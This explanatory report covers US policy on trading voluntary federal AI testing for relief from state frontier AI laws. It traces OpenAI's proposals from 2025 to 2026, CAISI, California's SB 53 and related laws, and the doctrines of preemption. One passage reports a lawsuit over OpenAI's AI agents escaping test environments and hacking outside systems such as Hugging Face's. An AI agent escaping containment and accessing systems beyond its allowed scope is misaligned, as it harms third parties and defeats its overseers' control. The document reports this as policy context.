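# Voluntary federal AI testing in exchange for relief from state AI laws

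## Background: federal testing, state AI laws and preemption

A US policy proposal would exempt frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, from some of the state laws that apply to them if they voluntarily let a federal body test their models. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, proposed this to the White House in March 2025. Developers, legislators and state officials have since argued over whether versions of it would add to public oversight of frontier AI or mainly shield developers from binding rules.

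### Testing a model before release

State laws identify frontier models by the computing power used to train them. California's threshold is more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, according to the law firm O'Melveny's *California Enacts First-of-its-Kind AI Safety Regulation* (2025). The heaviest duties fall on developers of these models with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

A company that is about to release such a model can give government evaluators early access to it, often through a connection to its own servers. The evaluators might then have the model look for a way into a practice computer network, or ask biologists to judge whether its answers would help someone make a pathogen. They may want a version with the refusals switched off, because a refusal reveals little about what the model could do for a user who got around it. They compare the results with those of earlier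 models or human experts and send their findings to the company, which can fix a weakness, add safeguards or release the model as it is. In a voluntary system, the test is not an approval, and a bad result does not delay the release.

Testing a model before release takes time, and delay hurts its developer. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, President Trump declined in May 2026 to sign an executive order that would have set a 90-day period of early access, then signed a nearly identical order on June 2 with a 30-day limit. That order set up a voluntary program under the Treasury and two security agencies. The program may build on testing the Commerce Department already does.

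### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The Commerce Department's testing body began as the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration announced in November 2023. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurement methods and technical standards but does not regulate companies. OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic signed the institute's first testing agreements in August 2024.

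On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. In the department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed in the name of national security. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) presented the change as another sign that the Trump administration put innovation first. But CAISI stayed within NIST and continued the testing work, with instructions to sign voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that could threaten national security.

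Lutnick's list of tasks for CAISI also includes work on guidelines and voluntary standards, and defending American companies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. It does not include licensing models, fining developers or blocking releases. A voluntary testing agreement gives CAISI access to a model, but no law requires a developer to sign one or continue with it.

CAISI also lacks a firm basis in statute. In *A view from DC*, a column for the privacy association IAPP, Cobun Zweifel-Keegan called it the government's "voluntary testing ground" and noted that a June 2026 House draft would formally authorize its existence and role. That draft would not let any federal agency veto a model's release. Trump's order of the same week also disclaimed any intent to create mandatory licensing, although Davis Wright Tremaine questioned whether officials might use the review period to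 extract concessions from developers. Senate negotiators went further and drafted a bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Congress had not enacted such a power by December 2026.

### The state laws at stake

Four state measures recur throughout the debate. Three of them became law.

- California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safety protocols. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024.
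- California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires developers to publish safety information and report serious incidents. Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto, and most of its requirements took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Jenner & Block.
- New York's RAISE Act, short for Responsible AI Safety and Education, imposes similar duties. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027.
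- Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, adds independent audits to the same general model. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026, as reported in WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). Illinois laws that pass in the spring session ordinarily take effect the following January 1, unless they name another date.

The resemblance between these laws matters to the argument about relief because developers and their allies in Congress warn of a "patchwork" in which every state has its own rules. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) instead describes the Illinois signing as part of a push for a national framework built by the states.

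SB 53 has the longest record of the three, though it is still short. In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was confident of its compliance. By August the company was asking California to add rules to SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

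### Preemption

Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. It follows from the Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution, which puts valid federal law above conflicting state law. Courts distinguish three forms, which the rules for cars can illustrate.

In express preemption, Congress states in a statute that federal law displaces state law. For example, once a federal safety standard covers an aspect of a new car's performance, such as its headlights, federal law lets a state keep its own standard on that aspect only if it is identical to the federal one. A state therefore cannot require brighter headlights on every new car.

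Field preemption does not require such a clause. Courts infer it when federal regulation of a subject is so thorough, or the federal interest so dominant, that Congress must have meant to leave the states no room. Federal law occupies the field of radiation safety at nuclear plants, for example, but not the field of cars as a whole, since states license drivers and set speed limits.

Conflict preemption applies when a company cannot obey both federal and state law, or when the state law obstructs Congress's goals. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court rejected a lawsuit against Honda for selling a 1987 car without a driver's airbag. Federal regulators had deliberately given manufacturers a choice of restraint systems, and a duty under local law to install airbags would have removed that choice.

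States also preempt local laws. California's SB 53, as O'Melveny pointed out, bars cities and counties from regulating how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

The main proposals in Congress rely on express preemption, so their effect depends heavily on their wording. One example is the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released on June 4, 2026 (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). It would stop states for three years from adopting or enforcing any law that "specifically regulates" the development of an AI model, but would leave in place laws of general applicability and laws on what happens after a model is deployed.

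The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* says the clause would probably affect the California, New York and Illinois laws most. It also says some state laws would be hard to classify. A law on how companies offer chatbots to the public looks like a deployment rule, for example, but that is less clear if a company can comply only by changing how it trains the model. According to Capitol Releases, Obernolte and Trahan later turned part of the draft into the FRONTIER Act, a bill with narrower preemption of state law.

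### Safe harbors, deemed compliance and liability shields

Preemption, safe harbors, deemed compliance and liability shields give a company different kinds of protection, though people in this debate often speak of them as one thing. Suppose a state requires every large frontier developer to publish a document on how it manages catastrophic risk, and one developer has signed a testing agreement with CAISI.

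If Congress preempts a state's publication requirement, the state can no longer enforce it, and its legislature cannot undo the preemption. The developer then has to publish only what federal law separately requires. Congress can preempt the requirement for all developers or only for those that agree to testing.

A safe harbor leaves a state requirement in force but protects a company from liability or penalties if the company meets a stated condition, which here would be participation in federal testing. A developer that dropped out of testing would lose this protection. Either Congress or the state could write such a provision.

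Under deemed compliance, a state treats a developer as complying with its law if the developer meets another standard. The state picks that standard and can later stop recognizing it. California's SB 53 already contains a narrow version of this rule. The state's emergency services office may designate federal incident-reporting rules that are at least as strict as California's, and a developer that declares it will follow those rules, and does so, counts as meeting the state reporting duty. A rule that accepted a testing agreement in place of the whole statute would be far broader.

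A liability shield protects against lawsuits, typically claims for damages by people who say they were harmed, but it need not remove any duty. A developer shielded from private suits might still have to publish its document, and the state might still fine it for failing to. Zweifel-Keegan noted that the Great American AI Act draft would shield a different group, the private auditors who check developers' safety practices.

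These devices can overlap. A federal statute could preempt state law only for companies in a testing program, which would make preemption conditional, like a safe harbor. OpenAI's original offer is close to this.

Relief from frontier AI statutes would also leave much other state law in place. On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over incidents in which its AI agents escaped test environments and hacked outside systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. The claims rest on public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). Bonta also accuses the company of answering subpoenas with little more than public material (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out over a problem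 that every major AI lab has identified. Because public nuisance and unfair competition law apply to businesses of every kind, the June draft's exception for general laws would probably let a suit like this proceed.

### Floor and ceiling

A federal floor sets a minimum and lets states demand more. The federal minimum wage is a floor, and many states require employers to pay more. A federal ceiling stops states from demanding more, as with the headlights.

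Whether a federal AI law sets a floor or a ceiling would affect how long developers have to report a critical safety incident, such as a theft of model weights that leads to injury. The Great American AI Act draft would generally give them 15 days, the same as California, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. The 72-hour rules would stand if the federal deadline were a floor, but if it were a ceiling, developers everywhere would have 15 days, except in emergencies, for which the draft sets a 24-hour limit.

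Congress can also limit state law without imposing any federal duty. A 2025 proposal would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws that regulate AI models, without putting federal safety rules in their place. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill. That autumn, supporters of preemption tried to include it in the annual defense bill, and 36 state attorneys general objected in a letter made public in the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025). The final defense bill left preemption out. Trading relief from state law for voluntary testing would add federal testing, but developers would not have to continue it unless Congress made that a condition of the relief.

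### Main events, March 2025 to December 2026

- March 2025: OpenAI proposes relief from state laws for developers that share models with the federal institute.
- June 3, 2025: The US AI Safety Institute becomes CAISI.
- July 1, 2025: The Senate votes 99–1 against a moratorium on state AI laws.
- September 29, 2025: Newsom signs SB 53.
- November 25, 2025: 36 state attorneys general oppose preemption through the defense bill.
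- December 2025: Trump orders the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and Hochul signs the RAISE Act.
- January 1, 2026: Most of SB 53 takes effect.
- June 2, 2026: Trump sets up a voluntary program of early federal access to frontier models.
- June 4, 2026: Obernolte and Trahan release the Great American AI Act draft.
- July 6, 2026: Pritzker signs SB 315.
- July 2026: Obernolte and Trahan introduce the FRONTIER Act.
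- August 2026: OpenAI asks California to add rules to SB 53.
- September 14, 2026: News reports describe a Senate draft with a federal power to block models and preemption of state AI laws.
- November 16, 2026: California sues OpenAI under its general laws.
- December 2026: Congress has still not preempted the state frontier AI laws, and the RAISE Act is weeks from taking effect.

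## OpenAI's March 2025 offer and the case for it

In January 2025 President Trump ordered officials to write an AI Action Plan, and in February the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked the public what the plan should contain. The government's archive, NITRD's *Comments Received in Response to*, holds 10,068 replies. OpenAI replied on March 13 with a 15-page submission from Chris Lehane, its vice president of global affairs (Lehane, 2025). Most of the submission concerns export controls, copyright, infrastructure and government use of AI. The offer on testing and state law comes first, under the heading "Preemption: Ensuring the Freedom to Innovate", and takes up little more than a page.

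### The terms

OpenAI proposed a "tightly-scoped framework for voluntary partnership" between the federal government and AI companies. Companies would give the government "learnings and access, where appropriate" in exchange for relief from state bills. Lehane said this extended a "tradition" of such trades but gave no example.

The Commerce Department would oversee the framework in coordination with the "AI Czar", the White House's lead adviser on AI, "perhaps by reimagining the US AI Safety Institute". The framework would give American AI companies "a single, efficient 'front door'" to the government. For instance, a developer worried that its model could help someone build a weapon could go to one office, which would bring in experts from the defense, energy or intelligence agencies. However, Meyer (2025) wrote in *OpenAI points to China as reason why it should escape copyright rules*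 that the Trump administration had already "gutted" the institute through mass firings.

Large companies and start-ups would take part "on a purely voluntary and optional basis". The government would learn about their models' risks and about capabilities useful for national security, partly through "sandbox and testing capabilities on the secure premises of federal agencies". A sandbox here is an isolated computing environment. Testing on secure premises would let evaluators use classified material, which cannot go onto a company's ordinary servers. Lehane did not specify whether developers would hand over the model itself or only a connection to it, or whether testing would happen before release.

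Under the framework, officials would also compare American AI with that of competitors and adversaries, and check foreign models for back doors. They would coordinate technical standards for evaluating frontier models and guarding against national security risks, but the offer would not require companies to meet those standards.

Besides relief from state law, the government would give companies "tools and classified threat intelligence" to deal with cyberattacks, with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and with economic espionage by China. It would protect the information they shared. It would also create "glide paths" to government contracts, including national security work, and lower the barriers to companies' own national security work.

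The help with contracts could be valuable. Later in the submission, Lehane wrote that the main federal security approval for cloud software takes 12 to 18 months, compared with one to three months for commercial approval. The clearance a company needs for classified projects can take a year or longer. Meyer saw "no small degree of chutzpah" in OpenAI's suggestion that the government use contracts to persuade OpenAI and its peers to sign up.

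In return, participants would receive "liability protections including preemption from state-based regulations that focus on frontier model security". Lehane's only example of such a regulation was California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom had vetoed almost six months earlier. OpenAI had publicly opposed that bill (Nguyen, 2025, *What does OpenAI really want from Trump?*). The bill would have imposed security requirements and legal liability on frontier developers and protected whistleblowers. No state had a comparable law in force in March 2025, so OpenAI was asking for protection mainly from laws that states might pass later.

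That protection was the main thing OpenAI wanted in return, but the White House could not grant it on its own. In a footnote, Lehane acknowledged that preemption of "existing or prospective state laws will require an act of Congress". Federal agencies could, however, test models without new legislation, as the AI Safety Institute's 2024 agreements had shown. The footnote drew attention again in December 2025, when Trump announced an executive order against state AI laws. A commentary in the National Law Review suggested that OpenAI might already have "undermined the legal foundation" for the order.

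### What the text leaves open

The offer is ambiguous about which state laws it covers. Its opening paragraph would give companies relief from "the 781 and counting proposed AI-related bills" of that year, but its last clause covers only state rules on frontier model security. Few of the pending bills were about that. Nguyen described bills on political deception, nonconsensual intimate imagery and the use of AI to run utilities during natural disasters, and one that encouraged using AI to search school libraries for objectionable content. The IAPP noted that some of the bills placed no requirements on private companies.

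Suppose a state banned deceptive AI videos of election candidates and made developers partly responsible for them. If the relief covered every state AI law, a developer could escape this ban by letting federal officials test its models for help with bioweapons. If the relief covered only frontier security rules, the ban would still apply.

Readers at the time interpreted the offer both broadly and narrowly. The lawyer Oliver Roberts defended it in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Preemption Request Highlights State Laws’ Downsides* (2025), writing of the pending bills that federal preemption "could eliminate them instantly". A Bloomberg news report, which Insurance Journal republished, quoted the clause on frontier model security. That narrower reading fits better with the phrase "tightly-scoped" and with the choice of SB 1047 as the example. Even so, the words "liability protections including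 preemption" imply that participants would get other protections too. Lehane did not describe these, but they could include a shield against private lawsuits.

The offer also does not specify what a company would have to do to keep its protection. Lehane wrote of "participating companies" but did not define participation. A developer might let officials test one model in January and then release a much stronger one untested in June. The submission does not establish whether state law would apply to the June model, how much access the developer would have had to give in January, or who would decide.

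Lehane also did not explain what would follow from a bad result. If federal testers found that a model gave serious help to someone making a pathogen, the developer would have no stated duty to fix the problem, postpone the release or tell the public, and would face no stated risk of losing its protection from state law. This is hard to reconcile with the principle he set out three pages earlier, that developers get freedom in exchange for following "clear, common-sense technical standards" and "being held accountable when they don't".

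OpenAI was writing a one-page proposal to a White House office, not a bill, and Congress could have added conditions in the legislation that the footnote called for. But those conditions determine how much the public would get from the trade. Having to submit every frontier model and fix serious problems before release would be a real constraint on a developer. Under the terms as written, a developer could have met its side of the bargain by doing very little.

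### The case for the exchange

Supporters of the offer can argue that the federal government has relevant knowledge that states lack. To judge whether a model's answer about a nerve agent is dangerous, an evaluator has to know which steps in making the agent are hard, and some of that knowledge is classified. Federal weapons laboratories and intelligence agencies have access to it, but state technology and emergency offices generally don't. Lehane told Bloomberg that state oversight would not be "anywhere near as good as what the federal level would be".

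Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, partly agreed. They thought the case for federal regulation was strongest for the development of AI models, "a national industry where the federal government is building unique expertise". But they thought universal preemption was probably unnecessary, and that state experiments with transparency rules might be valuable in the near term. A state does not need classified knowledge to make a developer publish its safety plan. Federal expertise is therefore a good reason to have federal tests, but a weaker reason to give up state transparency laws.

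A second argument is that states could create too many different rules. Nguyen reported that states were considering 893 AI bills less than 80 days into 2025, compared with 734 in all of 2024. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a right-leaning think tank, told her that no other policy area had ever had so many bills so early in a year. Roberts warned that companies could face 50 different safety standards, sets of reporting requirements and reporting agencies. In comments that Just Security collected, the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, wrote that the patchwork of state privacy laws already hindered innovation and made it harder to serve consumers.

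Fifty sets of rules would burden small companies most, because much of the cost of compliance does not depend on a company's size. A start-up with 20 employees needs roughly the same legal advice about a new reporting rule as a company with 20,000, but has far less money to pay for it. OpenAI therefore asked for a sandbox for start-ups and for relief that would help "AI companies of all sizes".

This argument supports the broad version of the offer much better than the narrow one. SB 1047 would have applied to developers of the largest models, and very few start-ups train those. Most small companies would benefit only if the relief also covered the hundreds of other bills, which have little to do with what federal testers look for. There are also fewer laws than bills. The Carnegie researchers wrote in September 2025 that only Colorado had passed a sweeping AI law with extensive requirements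 for developers, and that the state's leaders were already considering revisions.

Another of Roberts's points does apply to frontier safety laws. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic are all headquartered in California, so a single California law could "effectively dictate AI policy for the rest of the country". People in other states would be affected without having voted for the legislators who passed it. This objection would hold even if no other state passed an AI law. Eight Democratic members of Congress had urged Newsom to veto SB 1047, which Roberts took as a sign that state and federal priorities had diverged.

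Lehane himself emphasized China. He listed state regulation among the Chinese government's advantages in AI because state laws are "easier to enforce with domestic AI companies" than with Chinese ones. California can fine a company in San Francisco, but it has little power over a laboratory in Hangzhou that has no American office and lets anyone download its model. If compliance is expensive, American developers bear a cost that their Chinese competitors avoid. Lehane called the result "regulatory arbitrage". OpenAI cited the R1 model, which the Chinese company DeepSeek had released earlier that year, as evidence that the American lead was "not wide and is narrowing".

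A commentary in Lawfare also warned that a patchwork of state rules could hold back American AI at a critical moment in the competition with China. It quoted Brett Guthrie, chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, as saying that the country could not compete if it regulated as Europe or California does. The strength of this argument depends on how much state laws would slow American developers, which OpenAI did not estimate. OpenAI also did not estimate the cost of complying with SB 1047 or identify a model that a state law had delayed.

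The argument most specific to OpenAI's offer is about incentives. A company that volunteers for testing gives up staff time, risks a delay and shows outsiders its unreleased work, so it may reasonably want something in return. Lehane told Bloomberg that "part of the incentive" ought to be that "you don't have to go through the state stuff". On this view, relief from state law could lead many companies to volunteer without a federal licensing system, which the administration did not want.

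Under this design, state laws would encourage developers to join the federal program. A developer that refused federal testing would still have to obey state laws, so stricter ones would give it a stronger reason to participate. This works only if participation is demanding enough to be worth rewarding, and OpenAI left out the conditions that would make it so. The design also assumes that developers would not volunteer without relief from state laws. Meyer (2025), in *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation*, pointed out that most of the top AI companies, including OpenAI, had already committed to testing under President Biden without being offered such relief.

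### What other developers asked for

Google also wanted preemption but did not offer testing in return. In its *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025), dated the same day as OpenAI's submission, Google asked the administration to support preemption of state laws that affect frontier models. It called this "properly a federal prerogative" and wanted a "unified national framework" focused on national security. In a separate chapter on international policy, Google endorsed voluntary evaluations of major AI risks, led by the Commerce Department and NIST, but it did not tie its request for preemption to them.

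Google's proposed trade of testing for relief involved foreign governments, not American states. A developer would work with its "home government" on narrow, rigorous tests of capabilities that bear on national security. Under this plan, which Google summed up as "test once, run everywhere", other countries would accept the results and let the developer into their markets without further government evaluations.

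Anthropic supported federal testing without asking for relief from state laws. In its March 6 submission, Anthropic (2025) urged the administration to keep the AI Safety Institute and build on the institute's testing agreements with developers. It also asked for classified computing facilities for testing and a federal team with both technical and national security expertise. It based its argument partly on its own model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had become better at supporting some aspects of biological weapons development. Anthropic had found this in internal tests and checked it in voluntary exercises with the American and British institutes.

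Anthropic also wrote that the government should require developers to test for critical national security risks if evidence showed that AI systems posed them, but that officials first needed the capacity to gather that evidence. Anthropic did not ask for preemption of state law in its submission.

Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* reported that Meta devoted most of its submission to arguing for open models, which anyone can download and modify, and that the word "safety" did not appear in the submission. Meta also warned that fragmented state rules would raise compliance costs and stifle innovation, according to PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want*. Neither article mentions an offer of testing in return for relief from state laws.

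OpenAI was therefore the only one of these four developers known to have tied voluntary testing to relief from state laws. In its submission, Google sought preemption and accepted voluntary tests without making either a condition of the other. In Anthropic's submission, the company was willing to continue testing without any such relief.

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, argued for preserving the AI Safety Institute because states would otherwise write their own rules "without clear federal guidance", according to comments that Just Security reproduced. On this reasoning, good federal work on standards would make state laws more consistent, or persuade states that they needed fewer, without Congress having to displace any.

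### The missing national framework

Dean Ball, then at the Mercatus Center, a libertarian research center, shared OpenAI's concern about the states but expressed early doubts about its proposal for preemption. In 2024, he and the law professor Alan Rozenshtein had warned about the effect of a patchwork of state laws on American AI. He told Nguyen, writing for The Verge, that OpenAI's proposal "confuses me a little bit, as someone who's thought about this issue a lot".

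Nguyen pointed out that when Congress preempts state law, it usually has a federal law to put in its place, but OpenAI's proposal contained no national framework to replace state rules. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, was blunter, discussing the proposal in *OpenAI 11 America Action Plan* under the heading "OpenAI Requests Immunity".

OpenAI did not respond to Nguyen's request for comment. Participation would be optional and nobody would have to follow the technical standards the testing program produced, so a developer could lose its state duties without taking on any federal ones. This weakens the possible defense that the program was itself the national framework and that its standards would eventually function as rules.

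Roberts accepted that possibility. He thought Congress could set federal standards for frontier models, or could "simply prevent the states from doing so without any federal standards". That position is coherent for someone who believes early AI regulation does more harm than good, but it is harder for OpenAI to defend because the company also told the White House that developers should be accountable for meeting safety standards.

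### The response in the AI Action Plan

The administration soon adopted some of OpenAI's suggestions. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Lutnick turned the AI Safety Institute into CAISI and made it the industry's main government contact for testing, a role close to the "front door" in Lehane's submission. Companies that took part, however, got no relief from state law.

In July, a few weeks after the Senate rejected the moratorium on state AI laws, the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) recommended that federal AI funding not go to states with "burdensome AI regulations", but said states should stay free to adopt "prudent laws" that do not hold back innovation too much. The plan put pressure on state governments through their budgets, whereas OpenAI had wanted a legal exemption for individual companies. Under the plan, a developer would have the same duties under state law whether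 or not it let CAISI test its models.

The plan did support federal testing. *President Trump’s AI Action Plan Misses the Mark*, by the advocacy group Public Knowledge, criticized much of the plan but praised its commitment to developing AI evaluation and to leading internationally on the evaluation of national security risks. Anthropic's *Thoughts on America’s AI Action Plan* also welcomed the emphasis on safety testing, but called for transparency standards for AI development, which the plan did not include.

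## How OpenAI's proposal changed, August 2025 to September 2026

With no federal exemption coming, OpenAI made a version of its offer to California in August 2025, while the state's legislature was considering SB 53.

### The letter to Governor Newsom

In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, an August 11 letter to Governor Newsom, Lehane (2025) asked California to "consider frontier model developers compliant with its state requirements" if they either signed a "parallel regulatory framework", such as the European Union's Code of Practice, or entered into "a safety-oriented agreement with a relevant US federal government agency", such as CAISI. The letter did not name the bill.

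The Code of Practice sets out how developers of general-purpose models can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Developers that don't sign the code must still follow the Act in the European market, whereas no comparable law backs a CAISI agreement.

Lehane asked for deemed compliance rather than preemption. California would have granted the relief, so OpenAI would not have needed an act of Congress. The rule would have applied only in California, though Lehane hoped other states would use it as a model.

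OpenAI could have qualified without doing anything new, because it had already committed to CAISI evaluations and had announced a week earlier that it would sign the code. California would have decided whether to adopt the rule, but the developer and federal officials would have set the terms of any testing agreement. Lehane did not specify what tests an agreement had to include, or whether a developer that ended its agreement would lose its protection.

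The next day, in a post about the letter, OpenAI (2025) repeated its warning about a patchwork of state rules and asked California to exempt small developers from duplicative ones.

The main objection to the letter is that a developer can sign an agreement without complying with it. *The Safe Harbor Trap*, published in the newsletter nomadsvagabonds, distinguished harmonization from substitution. Governments that harmonize their rules align definitions and cut duplicate paperwork, but each keeps its power to enforce. Under substitution, one government accepts another's framework in place of its own law. Suppose a developer signed the EU code and then released a model in California without the risk assessment the code calls for. European officials might act if the developer also sold the model in Europe, but California could not, because the signature alone would have satisfied state law.

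Lehane answered, as he had in March, that federal bodies can do testing "that a state simply cannot do", so states that care about safety should give developers a reason to work with those bodies. nomadsvagabonds accepted the point about classified testing but replied that California can collect incident reports and protect whistleblowers without it.

### What SB 53 allows

Newsom signed SB 53 seven weeks after the letter. OpenAI, which had not endorsed the bill, said it was pleased that California had created "a critical path toward harmonization with the federal government" (Fortune, 2025). The statute provides a much narrower path than Lehane had requested.

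California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal incident-reporting standard that developers can choose to meet in place of the state's. The standard must come from a law, regulation or guidance document intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk, according to the text on the legal site Counsel Stack. A developer that opts in counts as compliant only "to the extent" that it meets the federal standard, and it violates California law if it falls short. The office must withdraw the designation if the federal standard no longer qualifies.

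This provision covers only incident reporting. It deems a developer compliant with "this section" of the act, and that section's duty for developers is to report critical safety incidents. According to the copy of the act posted by the law firm Sidley, large developers must still publish a frontier safety framework and send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. In *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message*, Newsom (2025) also described the provision as a pathway for "critical incident-reporting requirements" and left any wider alignment with federal standards to later legislation.

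Suppose Congress required developers to report to CAISI by California's deadlines, and the state office designated that law. A developer that reported a theft of model weights to CAISI on time would satisfy both governments with one report. If it reported a month late, California could still penalize it.

Neither of Lehane's two routes fits the provision, because the EU code is not federal and a testing agreement is a contract with one company, not a law, regulation or guidance document. California adopted deemed compliance but made it depend on what a developer does, which answers the objection that a developer can sign a commitment without complying with it.

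### The Illinois liability bill

Both routes reappeared in an Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444; Illinois General Assembly, 2026), which Senator Bill Cunningham introduced in February 2026. OpenAI backed the bill, according to *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* (Munis, 2026). This time, the reward for developers would be protection from liability for "critical harms", which include the death or serious injury of 100 or more people through a chemical or biological weapon that a model helped to create.

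To qualify, a developer must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. It must also have published a safety protocol, followed it before releasing the model, and published a transparency report. A developer that has produced a similar protocol can also meet these requirements by agreeing to be bound by the EU's safety requirements or by signing a federal testing agreement.

SB 3444 is more precise than the letter about what such an agreement must contain. The agreement must give the agency access to the developer's frontier models, provide for evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and let the government release information about its evaluations of models already on the market. The developer must certify to the state attorney general that its agreement qualifies. But the bill does not require a good test result or any response to a bad one. Read literally,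 it would also accept the agreement in place of proof that the developer had followed its own protocol.

An OpenAI spokesperson said the bill's approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while still getting the technology to people and businesses. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that liability for highly dangerous activities typically does not depend on a company's state of mind, so requiring proof of intent or recklessness held developers to a very low standard. Gabriel Weil of Touro University said developers would get "near total protection from liability" in exchange for meeting a very weak requirement. Anthropic opposed the bill as a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Illinois later enacted SB 315, which OpenAI also supported.

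### The June 2026 blueprint

OpenAI made a much larger proposal to Congress in June. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), dated June 2 and published June 3, lays out a federal framework based on what the company calls "reverse federalism", in which states develop similar safety laws first and Congress then turns them into national law. OpenAI named SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the foundation.

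Under the framework, federal law would require developers to:

- evaluate their models for severe risks and put safeguards in place;
- publish safety frameworks and transparency reports;
- hire an independent auditor every year, if they are large;
- report critical safety incidents;
- secure unreleased model weights;
- protect whistleblowers.

Companies that broke these rules would face enforceable consequences. Two months after its support for SB 3444 became news, OpenAI also wrote that liability rules "should not provide blanket safe harbors from responsibility".

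In return, Congress would preempt state laws "that seek to regulate the same frontier safety risks". States could still legislate on matters such as youth protection, electricity and AI education. The preemption would cover every developer, whereas the 2025 offer reserved it for companies that volunteered for testing.

Once CAISI had enough expertise and capacity, its evaluation would become mandatory for the most capable models before public release. CAISI would recommend safeguards but would not "approve or block deployments". The developer would publish the findings and its response, then decide whether to release the model.

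CAISI's capacity would affect both when mandatory testing began and whether models were evaluated before release. Testing would not become mandatory until CAISI was ready, and OpenAI did not specify who would decide that. After that, CAISI would have a deadline set by law. If it missed the deadline for any reason, including a lack of staff or hardware, the developer could "deploy without penalty". For example, if the limit were 45 days and three developers submitted models in the same month, but CAISI had staff to evaluate only two, the third developer could release its model on day 46 without a completed evaluation.

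In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, Fatima Faisal Khan (2026) criticized this part of the blueprint as "a mandate whose failure mode is automatic permission". The rule would be weakest when CAISI was most overloaded. Khan suggested a time-limited extension instead. Even a completed evaluation would not stop a release, so Khan thought the "mandatory" evaluation was closer to "advisory". Developers would have to disclose CAISI's findings and might face liability later, but neither would undo a catastrophe.

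Khan also recognized that the design had a legitimate purpose, which was to prevent any single government official from censoring a company's release. Dean Ball, who had been doubtful about OpenAI's 2025 proposal, thought this one seemed reasonable. He argued that testing by a civilian agency, mostly without classified material, would keep the process from turning into a licensing system. In *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, which quoted Ball, Zvi Mowshowitz expected that the national security agencies would act on a sufficiently alarming result whether or not the law gave them a veto, and that the major developers would cooperate. That may be true of an extreme result, but it is less certain for a serious, disputed one, because the developer would have commercial reasons to release the model and officials would have no clear power to stop it.

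State laws could also be preempted before the federal system works. Congress can preempt them with one clause, but Khan estimated that CAISI's methods and a supply of qualified auditors would take years to build. OpenAI wrote that preemption should come with the federal framework "in place", which could mean either that Congress had passed the law or that CAISI was able to do the testing.

The gap would affect some duties more than others. Khan considered the transparency rules the part of the blueprint closest to ready, because Congress could copy them from SB 53 and from reports that developers already publish. Audits and measurements of loss of control would take much longer. Several terms would also need definitions, including "severe risk", which the evaluation and whistleblower rules depend on. Khan pointed out that four years after a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks, the government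 still had not settled on a definition of a reportable incident.

Mowshowitz was more positive overall. He wrote that the blueprint far exceeded his expectations and could be the "Minimum Viable Deal" for people worried about catastrophic risk if the details were good. But he feared that fines would be too small to force compliance, that federal officials might not enforce the law or might enforce it selectively, and that Congress would water down state laws that were already weak. He would accept preemption of state rules that closely matched the federal ones, such as those on audits and published frameworks. He thought preempting all state action on frontier risk would give up a lot in return for "modest transparency", since Congress might never legislate on the subject again.

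The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) had already argued in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that a federal law should let agencies set standards and hold companies to them. ARI preferred the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature had passed, which required reasonable safeguards and told developers not to release models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. OpenAI agreed that the state laws should be a starting point and not the "endpoint", but its additions did not include a ban on releasing dangerous models.

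### From compatible state laws to mandatory national rules

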